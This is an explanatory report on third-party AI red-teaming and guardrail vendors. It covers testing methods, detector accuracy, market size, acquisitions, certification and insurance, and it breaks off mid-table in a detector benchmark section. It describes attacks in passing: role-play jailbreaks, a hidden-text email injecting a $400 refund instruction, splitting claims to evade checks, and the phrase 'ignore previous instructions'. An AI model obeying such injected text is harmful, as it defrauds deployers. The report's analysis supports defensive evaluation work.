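# Third-party AI safety and red-teaming vendors: how the market works and whether their tools reduce incidents

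## What do AI red-teaming and guardrail companies sell?

AI red-teaming and guardrail companies sell safety testing and filtering for AI systems that other organisations build or run. Red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking an AI system to find its faults before others do. A guardrail is software around a model that inspects inputs, outputs or tool results, and flags or blocks some of them. The vendors are third parties, separate from both the model's developer and the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the system to use with customers, staff or the public. Deployers can also build their own guardrails. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber built for its customer-facing agents.

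These companies mostly test large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and generate replies to the text they receive. Many of these models now run as agents. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to select and call a function, and includes the result in the next prompt.

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that answers questions in a chat window, reads the support inbox and can issue refunds. When an email arrives about a broken kettle, the agent fetches the message with one tool and looks up the order with another. The results are added to the model's input, which now includes text written by a stranger. Based on that input, the model calls the refund tool with an amount and drafts a reply.

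### Attacks, errors and incidents

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A visitor to the shop's chat window might get the model to write a scam message by asking it to play a character without rules. NIST lists this kind of role-play as a common method, along with encoding the request or translating it into a language that the safety training covered poorly.

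Prompt injection is text, placed in material an AI system reads, that the system treats as an instruction. For example, the kettle email could end with a line in white type saying that a manager has approved a $400 refund and that the assistant must pay it immediately. This can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST uses the term more broadly, calling this case "indirect" prompt injection and calling it "direct" when the user types the overriding instructions. Some products let a deployer run a separate check for each kind of attack. The service announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) has checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions.

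The agent can also lose the shop money with no attacker involved, for example by misreading a 30-day return rule and refunding an honest customer for a year-old kettle. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly contrasts an office assistant that obeys hidden instructions in an email and leaks company data with a chatbot that gives ordinary users false legal advice. The tests for these two problems also differ. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software-security foundation, distinguishes between attack testing, checking that a model does its job correctly, and conventional security testing.

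Many products address only attacks. A prompt-injection filter will correctly pass an honest customer's email because it contains no injection, but the AI agent handling the email can still issue a refund by mistake. A few guardrails cover more than attacks. Pal and colleagues built Uber's to reject both malicious requests and requests outside an agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice.

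A deployment incident is an event in real use in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a data leak or an unauthorised action. If the shop's agent issues the $400 refund, that is an incident, even if a clerk cancels the payment an hour later. The case of the year-old kettle is also an incident. Faults found in testing and blocked attacks are not incidents, as when a red team persuades a test copy of the agent to pay out $400, or when a filter removes the injected email before the agent receives it.

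### Testing the model and the application

A developer can hire an outside firm to attack the bare model before it has any customers. The findings can inform further training or a decision to delay release, but they reveal little about how the shop's agent will handle refunds, because the refund tool is the shop's own. Testing the finished application is a separate job. Testers email a copy of the agent, complete with its instructions, an order database and a dummy refund tool, and check whether it issues a refund. The buyer's guide summarised in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* puts agents that take actions in a separate category, and warns buyers against vendors who examine only what the model writes and ignore the tools it calls. OWASP, which publishes the guide, describes the weaker products as "jailbreak-only" in its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria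 for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*.

Human red teams begin with a threat model, which describes the system, its likely weak points and the people who might exploit or stumble on them. For the shop, one threat model might describe a fraudster who can send any email but cannot see the agent's instructions. The testers then work by hand, adapting each message to the last reply. If they learn that the agent pays claims under $50 without asking for a photograph, they may try ten claims of $49. The shop receives a list of faults with the steps that produced them. The threat model limits which faults the testers can find. CSET compares the exercise to testing a bank, where a team equipped with lockpicks will learn about the locks but very little about whether a clerk can be talked into opening the vault.

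Automated attack generators replace most of that labour with software. In the design NIST describes, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge model scores whether the response was harmful. The score can be used as a reward to train the attacker, so its prompts improve without a person revising them. The method requires only query access to the target. Simpler tools replay a fixed list of prompts. They are quick and easy to rerun but cannot follow up on a promising reply.

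The scoring of answers is a weak point in these tools. CSET's researcher examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. More than half used an AI system to score the answers. None had explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and the researcher found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. This is presumably why the OWASP guide calls for a person to verify every serious finding.

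The main result of such a test is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. If testers send the shop's agent 1,000 injected emails and 50 of them produce a refund, the rate is 5%. Another vendor with more effective emails might get 30% against the same agent. NIST cautions that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck would achieve, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test.

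Red teaming doesn't delay customers or block anyone's requests. It requires skilled people's time or, when automated, has computing costs for running the models involved. The deployer also has to fix the problems it finds.

### Filtering while the system runs

Once the agent is live, a guardrail can check what goes into the model and what comes out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) classes user messages, tool results and stored memory as inputs, and replies and tool calls as outputs. In the shop, an input check would examine the kettle email before the model receives it, and an output check would examine the refund call before it runs. Output checks generally take longer because they must wait for the model to finish writing.

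The simplest filters match patterns. For example, a rule might reject any text containing "ignore previous instructions". These rules are fast and easy to understand, but an attacker can often get past them by rephrasing.

A small classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each new text and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Buyers can often adjust the threshold themselves. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, for example, describes settings that let a customer flag only high-confidence matches or all matches down to low confidence. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages from customers.

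Two rates describe that trade. The true-positive rate is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 emails a month, of which 100 carry an injection, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 injected emails | 90 | 10 |
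| 99,900 harmless emails | 999 | 98,901 |

Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 flagged emails is an attack. Because harmless items vastly outnumber attacks in real traffic, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% rather than by overall accuracy. False alarms also accumulate within a task. When a detector flags a tool result, the system either drops the text or stops and asks a person, so the paper counts a task as blocked if any of its tool results is flagged. If an agent reads five results per task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 5% of its harmless tasks would be blocked.

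The most flexible filter is a larger language model used as a judge. In Liu's version, the judge receives the user's request and one tool result, and is asked whether the result contains text meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. The score is the probability that the judge answers "Yes" rather than "No". Because the question is in plain language, a deployer can rewrite it without training anything, but the answer depends heavily on the wording.

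Judges are slower. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares several defences on the same 480 synthetic queries to a programming tutor. Maiorano's own layered system, built around pattern rules, took 2.5 milliseconds and wrongly blocked none of the 111 harmless queries, but missed 46% of attacks. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, missed 38% and wrongly blocked four harmless queries. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can call a language model to make its checks, missed no attacks, but wrongly blocked 18 harmless queries and took about a second and a half. With only 111 harmless queries tested, the true false-positive rate of Maiorano's system could still be two or three percent, which in the shop's inbox would mean thousands of wrongly blocked emails a month.

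Some model-based checks are faster. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the guardrails it tested added no more than half a second, though one that reasons step by step before its verdict added much more. In *RealGuard* (2026), guard models that returned only a verdict took an average of 29 milliseconds for the smallest model and 68 for the largest. Generating a written explanation for auditors added another 218 to 245 milliseconds. False alarm rates vary at least as much as speed. In *SoK*, the highest rate was 22% on harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, and about 8% on ordinary prompts.

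The licence fee may be the smallest part of the cost. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) put the price of a content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. At 2,000 characters per email, the shop would pay $30 a month to screen its inbox. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* charges $0.10 per million tokens (word fragments) after two million free ones each month, so the same job would cost about $5. If a clerk spends three minutes on each of the 999 false alarms, the shop also pays for about 50 hours of work.

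For this reason, deployers often begin in monitoring mode, in which a guardrail records suspicious items but blocks nothing. Pal and colleagues call this "shadow mode" and use it to find legitimate requests that their rules did not allow for. The guardrail must be switched to blocking mode before it can stop an attack.

### Limits on actions, and logs

A shop can also restrict what the agent may do instead of filtering text. In a refund tool example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule allows one named user to process refunds below $500, and the system denies everything that no rule permits. The check runs outside the agent, on the tool request itself, so it applies however persuasive the email was. It also covers honest mistakes. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mentions agents that misinterpret business rules or exceed their authority. Content filters are not a substitute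 for this check. In an example from *AgentTrust* (2026), a general content classifier's verdict on a command that erases a computer's files depends on the surrounding words, not on the deletion being irreversible.

Rules can also be wrong. In AWS's example, the requirement is to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule as written permits only amounts under $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. The rule also allows the fraudulent $400 refund, and it would allow ten claims of $49 unless someone added a rule about totals.

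Logging is the last place where an outside firm can act. A useful log for the shop would record which email the agent read, which tools it called and with what amounts, and the result of each guardrail check. The log lets the deployer find refunds that should not have happened, ban the sender and fix the weakness, though it doesn't stop anything by itself. The OWASP guide recommends logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly.

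### From a good score to fewer incidents

The case for buying these products has three steps: the product scores well on a test; in use, it finds faults that someone repairs, or it blocks real attacks; and as a result, the buyer has fewer incidents than it otherwise would.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A detector may score well on a public collection of malicious prompts but do badly on the shop's inbox because, as Liu points out, an agent's detector mostly screens records, lists and confirmations. A red team may find that the agent pays repeated small claims, but the shop may never fix it.

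The number of blocked attacks is also a poor measure of prevented harm. In the example above, the filter stopped 90 injected emails and missed ten. If the model would have obeyed only half of all injections, the filter prevented 45 bad refunds, and five still went through. This assumes the filter and the model fail independently. NIST notes that detection systems may have failures correlated with those of the models they monitor. If the ten emails that got past the filter were also the ones best at fooling the model, all ten might succeed. An injection filter also doesn't prevent the agent's own errors. A shop with 20 bad refunds a month, four of them due to injection, would still have 16 after buying a perfect filter.

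Incidents are harder to count than blocked attacks because a filter records the attacks it blocks, while the deployer has to find the ones that got through. A company that buys better logging along with its filter may well record more incidents the following year only because it notices more of them.

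## How is the market structured, and what drives demand?

AI testing and filtering products come from six kinds of supplier: firms that test models for the labs that build them, firms that test finished business applications, specialist guardrail sellers, general security companies, cloud providers, and publishers of free software. Many companies fit more than one group. Since 2024, large security companies have bought many specialists, while investors have continued to fund new ones. According to the sellers, customers mostly want protection against breaches. Regulation, contracts, certificates and insurance add to demand, though buyers can meet most of these requirements without reducing incidents.

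### Who sells what to whom

The laboratories that build the most capable models pay outside firms to attack those models before release. One such firm is Gray Swan, a Carnegie Mellon University spin-off whose customers include laboratories whose models it evaluates. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its more than 20 customers, which also include ordinary businesses. This segment has few potential buyers, and they have their own red teams, so an outside firm has to offer something those teams lack. Gray Swan offers a large pool of testers, with more than 15,000 people taking part in Arena, its standing competition to break AI models. Its rivals include ActiveFence, which is moving into model security from content moderation. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025) lists the model developer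 Cohere as an ActiveFence client.

Deployers pay for tests of the applications they build around a model. Some hire consultants by the day, while others run automated attack software such as Promptfoo. Ordinary security firms also compete for this work. In *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), 50 AI security providers described what they sell. They most often named penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Smaller providers typically offered only one or two AI services.

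Prices vary widely. The providers estimated the annual cost per customer of 236 AI services, and 37% of them cost £50,000 or more, compared with 7% of ordinary software security services. Another 35% of the AI services cost the customer nothing. Some of those may be trials, since a few providers said their work was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Specialist guardrail sellers charge deployers for a filter on live traffic, and they compete on accuracy and speed. Fiddler, for example, advertises that its filtering models add less than 80 milliseconds to each request (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Fiddler also tests agents before launch, and Gray Swan sells both a guardrail and an automated attack tool, which it trains on attacks that people invent in Arena. Combining testing and filtering is useful because a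 newly discovered attack can quickly become training data for the filter. It also means that the company earns more when its tests find faults that its filter can block.

Broad security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco sell firewalls, monitoring software and other defences to large organisations. They now add AI testing and filtering to the products those customers already buy. The buyer is usually the head of information security, who may well prefer adding a feature from an existing supplier to taking on a new supplier with its own contract and dashboard.

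Cloud providers have a similar advantage. A shop that runs its agent on Amazon's or Google's servers can turn on their filters without looking for a vendor. At the list prices given earlier, screening the shop's inbox would cost no more than about $360 a year. A specialist charging £50,000 would have to prevent many $400 refunds to justify the difference.

The shop could spend even less by using free software. Meta lets anyone download the weights for Prompt Guard, the small classifier in Maiorano's comparison, and Nvidia publishes the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. The shop would pay only for computing and for the staff who run and adjust the filter. Attacks that the filter misses might also cost it money, and Prompt Guard missed many of Maiorano's. There are also free testing tools, and the open version of Promptfoo is one of the most popular.

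### How large is the market?

Estimates of the market's size differ mainly because they measure different things. The narrowest official count comes from DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), which found 32 UK firms that specialise in securing AI systems. Together they had an estimated £69.4 million in revenue and the equivalent of 417 full-time staff, up from 277 in the previous study. That revenue is about 0.5% of the £14.7 billion earned by all UK cyber security firms.

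Another 79 firms offer AI security alongside other services, which brings the total to 111. Together they employ over 171,000 people, of whom only about 14,720 work in cyber security of any kind. DSIT could not determine how much of this work concerned AI. An estimate that included all these firms' revenue would mostly measure other business.

The official figure is much larger for "AI assurance", which means checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as security. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 firms with £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly the value of what they produce minus the cost of what they buy in. Third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of that market. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, attributes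 about £360 million of the total to 84 specialised firms, which is still five times the revenue of the 32 AI security specialists.

Forecasts of the UK AI assurance market's growth are less reliable than counts of its current size. An earlier UK government report projected that the market would reach £6.5 billion by 2035, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*. The 2025 roadmap projects over £18.8 billion for the same year. Both forecasts start from about £1 billion and 524 firms. The higher one assumes that barriers to widespread AI adoption will be addressed, so it describes a hoped-for outcome as much as a likely one.

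Prompt Security's directory listed 457 vendors worldwide in October 2026. Prompt Security is itself a vendor and has an interest in making the field look large. One of the companies listed has no revenue and three pilot customers. Only two of the directory's 14 categories, red teaming and runtime guardrails, closely match the products described here. Others cover identity checks for AI agents, browser security and isolated environments for running code.

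Market-research sellers often count investment, which isn't the same as sales. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) found 54 funding rounds worth about $1.43 billion between January 2024 and May 2026. Of the $439 million raised in 2026, $300 million went to two companies that don't mainly work on red-teaming or guardrails: LMArena, which ranks models, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings.

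The same analysis describes standalone guardrail and red-teaming companies as losing momentum with investors. It counted $51 million for guardrail companies in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in the first five months of 2026. The decline may partly reflect which companies the analysts included. The nine 2026 rounds they name add up to the full $439 million, so that total excludes the $40 million that Gray Swan announced on May 28. In September, HiddenLayer raised $100 million to expand its products for protecting AI systems while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). That round is larger than the $72 million New Market Pitch counted for all guardrail companies from the start of 2024 through May 2026.

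### Why security companies are buying the specialists

Eight security vendors spent "upwards of $2.0 billion" on AI security start-ups in 18 months, according to *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025) by the analyst firm Forrester. The prices Forrester lists, some of them estimates, total more than $2.5 billion. CrowdStrike, one of the eight, announced two more purchases in November 2026. It did not disclose the prices, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites figures reported by the Wall Street Journal. The table combines the two sources.

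| Buyer | Company bought | Price | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | New AI security product line |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Checking AI models |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | $400 million (reported) | Monitoring AI agents |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Governing AI use on company networks |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Guardrails for models and agents |
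| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detecting and responding to AI threats |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring the use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences around running models |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Managing risks from AI systems |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million (reported) | Automated attack tests |

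These are large sums for a young industry. At $1.30 to the pound, the reported price of Dreadnode alone is slightly more than the combined annual revenue of all 32 British specialists.

Sellers of software for building AI have made similar purchases. In December 2025, Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, bought Chatterbox Labs, a testing and guardrail company. Red Hat called guardrails and safety testing "table stakes" for a modern AI platform and said it planned to make the technology open source over time. In August 2026, Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance features to its development platform (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

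Forrester says the security companies bought start-ups because they were competing for skilled people, faster product launches and market position. Above all, each wanted to avoid being the only major player "without an AI security story". Start-ups had reason to sell because customers' security budgets were tight and small companies struggle to meet every country's demands for local staff and infrastructure.

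Most of these motives would apply even if the products prevented few incidents. An acquirer filling a gap in its catalogue needs a credible product and some well-known customers. High acquisition prices are therefore weak evidence that the tools work, although an acquirer with Cisco's technical staff could presumably spot a useless one.

Customers may still benefit. If the shop bought the combined product CrowdStrike plans, Dreadnode's software would try more than 100 attack methods on the refund agent before launch and rank the faults by severity. Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for protecting agents, would use those results to recommend improvements. Once the agent was live, Fiddler's software would record its decisions, and a new "AI Kill Switch" would let a person stop the agent. With separate vendors, the shop's own staff would have to pass each finding from the testers to whoever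 runs the filter.

The disadvantage is that the shop would depend on one company both to protect the agent and to say how well protected it is. Bundling also gives customers less reason to compare products. Forrester advises them to ask whether the AI features will be included in the platform or cost extra, and warns that integration takes time.

### OpenAI and Promptfoo

A different conflict arises when a model developer buys a testing company. OpenAI announced on March 9, 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, a 23-person company founded two years earlier, for an undisclosed price. Investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025 (Kovacs, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*).

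Promptfoo mattered more than its size suggests because so many developers used it. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had 130,000 active developers a month and was used by teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. Promptfoo also said its users included teams at Anthropic and Google, two of OpenAI's main competitors, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

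OpenAI (2026) plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside businesses. Frontier will include automated red teaming as a standard feature, as well as reports that customers can use to document their tests. The plan makes commercial sense because Frontier's agents work inside company systems, and a cautious customer will want evidence that the agents are safe before giving them access.

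OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo raises concerns about neutrality, because a deployer might use Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, and OpenAI would profit if the deployer chose its model. OpenAI could tilt the results without falsifying anything. Its engineers might put more effort into attacks that work on other companies' models, or choose a default judge model that is lenient towards OpenAI's style of reply. None of the accounts of the purchase alleges that OpenAI has done either. Competitors might also hesitate to test unreleased products with OpenAI's software.

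OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project and to keep it under its current licence. Webster and D'Angelo said Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". The open licence makes these promises somewhat more credible, because anyone can inspect the published attacks and scoring rules, and outside developers could copy the code and continue the project if OpenAI neglected it.

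The promises offer less protection to customers of the paid product, which OpenAI is merging into its own platform. They also don't cover which attacks the team works on next. Neither OpenAI nor the founders said when the promises end or named an outside body to check them. A deployer that wants to compare models can reduce the risk by repeating the tests with another company's tool.

The purchase also means that Promptfoo is no longer always a third party. It is still separate from both the developer and the deployer if the shop's agent runs on a Google model, but if the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the developer's own subsidiary is doing the testing.

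Other AI companies are also acquiring security expertise, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted in its review of that month's deals. In October 2026 Anthropic acquired Opaque Systems, whose technology uses a computer's hardware to protect sensitive data while AI systems use it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). That purchase does not raise the same problem, because Opaque's technology does not grade AI models.

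### Why customers buy

The UK survey is the best available account of demand, though its respondents are sellers. A large majority of providers said customers wanted protection against data breaches, service disruption or attacks through suppliers. Over half mentioned regulation, and just under half mentioned contracts. Only providers that had noticed strong interest were asked this question, so the sample is small. Sellers may also prefer to say that their customers want protection, rather than a way to meet regulatory or contractual requirements.

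When customers showed little interest, the usual explanations were that security wasn't a priority for them, that they underestimated the danger, or that they thought their existing defences were good enough. They might sometimes be right about their defences. For example, a shop whose agent can only answer questions about opening hours has little need for an expensive prompt-injection filter.

In the same survey, about 70% of providers said much higher customer demand would lead them to offer more AI security services, and half said legislation would. Individual providers suggested that purchasing rules could require customers to follow the government's AI security code, or that insurers could require certain protections. These suggestions imply that neither requirement was yet common in the UK when the survey ended in January 2026.

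### Laws and purchasing rules

The UK's AI Security Code of Practice helps sell testing even though it is voluntary. Half of the AI security providers in the survey said they refer to the code when creating or selling their services. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the disposal of its data and models, and it forms part of the basis for a European technical standard, EN 304 223.

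One of its requirements, as the survey summarised it, is to "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". How much testing this demands depends on what counts as appropriate. The shop could run a fixed list of 200 known attacks against its agent and reasonably say it had tested the system, without learning how the agent would handle a fraudster who adapts.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate those risks. These companies, which build the largest models, may use their own staff for the tests. The requirement supports demand among AI laboratories, but it does not oblige a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds to test that agent.

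Contracts probably affect more businesses. Suppose the shop rents its agent from a software company and asks for proof of security testing before signing. The software company commissions a red-team report and wins the contract. If the shop asked only whether a test had taken place, the software company met the condition even if it fixed none of the faults. Some providers told the UK researchers that interest can depend on the cycle of customers' contractual obligations, which suggests these customers buy when they need to show proof of testing.

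A better contract would name the agent and the tools it can use, require the supplier to fix serious faults by a set date, and cover a second test afterwards. To write those terms and judge the results, the shop would need expertise that many small deployers lack.

### Certificates

A certificate saves each customer from investigating every supplier. Two certificates come up often in this market, and they cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it manages its use of AI. It does not certify how a particular agent behaves. The shop could have a sound risk assessment procedure, a named person in charge and complete records, and its agent could still obey an injected email. Good management should help the shop notice and correct the problem, but certification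 does not require the shop to keep bad refunds below a set number.

AIUC-1 deals with agents directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind it, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a red-teaming vendor. The certification scheme has more than 50 requirements, covering security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. *What is AIUC-1*, by the voice AI company ElevenLabs, lists third-party testing against attacks among the security requirements. This creates demand for outside testing more explicitly than ISO/IEC 42001 or the UK code does. However, AIUC carries out the scheme's technical tests itself, which may limit how much business independent red-teaming firms gain.

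Certification combines those tests with an audit of documents and procedures. One auditor, the British standards company BSI, examines an applicant's policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between the annual audits, which is an advantage over a single test because both agents and attacks change during a year.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in the certification. It does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. A retailer could certify the assistant that answers product questions and leave out the one that issues refunds. The applicant also picks its auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Documents alone may satisfy some of the requirements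 on safety and effects on society.

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to the companies paying them before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on the insurance if certified agents caused harm.

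That argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and how many certified companies buy its insurance. When a certified company stays uninsured, AIUC collects a fee and risks only its reputation. Claims records would help settle the question by showing whether certified agents produce fewer or smaller claims than similar uncertified ones. If they do, the certificate would have some value to insurers and customers.

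For now, Zeltser recommends treating a certificate as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific protections. A customer should check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Insurance exclusions

General liability insurance covers a business against claims that it injured someone, damaged their property or harmed them in certain other ways, such as by defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording that many insurers use, introduced three optional clauses that remove cover for harm arising out of generative AI.

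Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three clauses that differ in breadth. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury or damage from a company's products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system able to create "content or responses" and so would include the shop's agent.

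Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a visitor that a competitor sells stolen kettles, and the competitor sues. If the shop's policy contains the broadest exclusion, the shop would have to pay for its own defence and any damages, unless another policy covered them. The exclusion makes no difference to the fraudulent $400 refund, because that is the shop's own financial loss, which general liability insurance would not have covered anyway.

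An insurance exclusion can increase demand, because a company that must pay for the harm its AI causes has more to gain from preventing it. This incentive is tied to actual losses, whereas a certificate or a contract can reward a company for passing a test. The exclusion does not require the deployer to test or filter anything, and buying a guardrail does not restore the lost cover unless an insurer agrees to offer it on that condition.

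It is unclear how many policies contain the new clauses, and Joe Lam, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, and predicted rapid adoption. She also expects some insurers to cover AI risks for a higher premium instead, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to businesses that use it everywhere.

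Deployers' cyber, property, professional or directors' insurance may cover some AI losses, such as those from a privacy breach or a supply-chain failure, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). But insurers can exclude AI from those policies too. The insurer Berkley has introduced an exclusion for directors' and professional liability insurance that applies to almost any use of AI, including a company's own AI policies and procedures. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse to cover a claim that managers had supervised the company's AI badly, however many tests they had commissioned.

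Some of the lawsuits that worry insurers have little to do with the faults that guardrails and red teams address. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, and another 10% concerned privacy, misuse of personal data and similar injuries. A filter might prevent some of the privacy cases by stopping an agent from revealing customer records, but it wouldn't prevent a patent claim over how a developer built the model.

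## How well do guardrails perform when someone other than the seller tests them?

In independent tests, the best guardrails catch most attacks and rarely flag harmless traffic, while the worst miss nearly every attack or block most harmless traffic. A product's results also depend heavily on the test. One free detector caught 95.1% of attacks in one collection and 2.1% in another. Most of these tests cover models that anyone can download, so there is less evidence about paid products.

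### Testing detectors on what agents read

In October 2026, Liu tested how well fifteen prompt-injection detectors handle the tool results that agents read. Most were among the most downloaded detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The rest were newer, and some were built for agents. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges. Liu left out two other detectors because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation in the sample. One of them also flagged plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

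Liu counted false alarms on tool results that were certain to be harmless because nobody had planted an attack in them. The results came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated workplaces that other researchers had built for testing agents. Each lists the tool calls that correctly solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, produced 339 results from 97 tasks. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, produced 1,533 results from 675 tasks.

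Liu then planted attacks in places where an outsider could write. In AgentDojo, one such place is the description of a calendar event. In τ-bench, Liu used product names, which a marketplace seller would normally supply. Liu ran the same calls again and compared each result with the clean version. Any result that had changed contained an attack.

This comparison avoids Liu's initial mistake of searching each result for the exact wording of the attack. AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the search missed every result that carried one of the most common attacks, and Liu's program labelled those results harmless. A detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

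The third test set was BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted into them. Detector developers often report BIPIA scores, and Mozilla.ai relied on the benchmark in a 2025 comparison to conclude that PIGuard, a free detector, was effective.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

To compare the detectors fairly, Liu adjusted each one's threshold until it flagged 1% of the harmless items, then counted the attacks it caught. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless results in the same set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the attacks.

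When attacks are rare, most alerts are false even at a false-positive rate of 1%, as with the shop's inbox. Suppose the shop's agent reads 10,000 tool results, and 10 of them contain an attack. A detector with a true-positive rate of 82.2%, the best Liu measured on AgentDojo, would flag about 8 of the attacks. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless results, so only about 8 of its 108 alerts would be real.

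The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alerts to be real. Liu's samples are too small to show whether any detector achieves that. The detector Wolf Defender flagged none of the 1,533 harmless τ-bench results, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless items later used to score the detectors. A deployer would have to choose a threshold in advance and would probably see somewhat worse results.

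### Detection changes from one test to another

The table shows eight of the detectors and both judges. The detection figures use the 1% false-positive rate. The last column uses each detector's default threshold, and a single false alarm blocks a task.

| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
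| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
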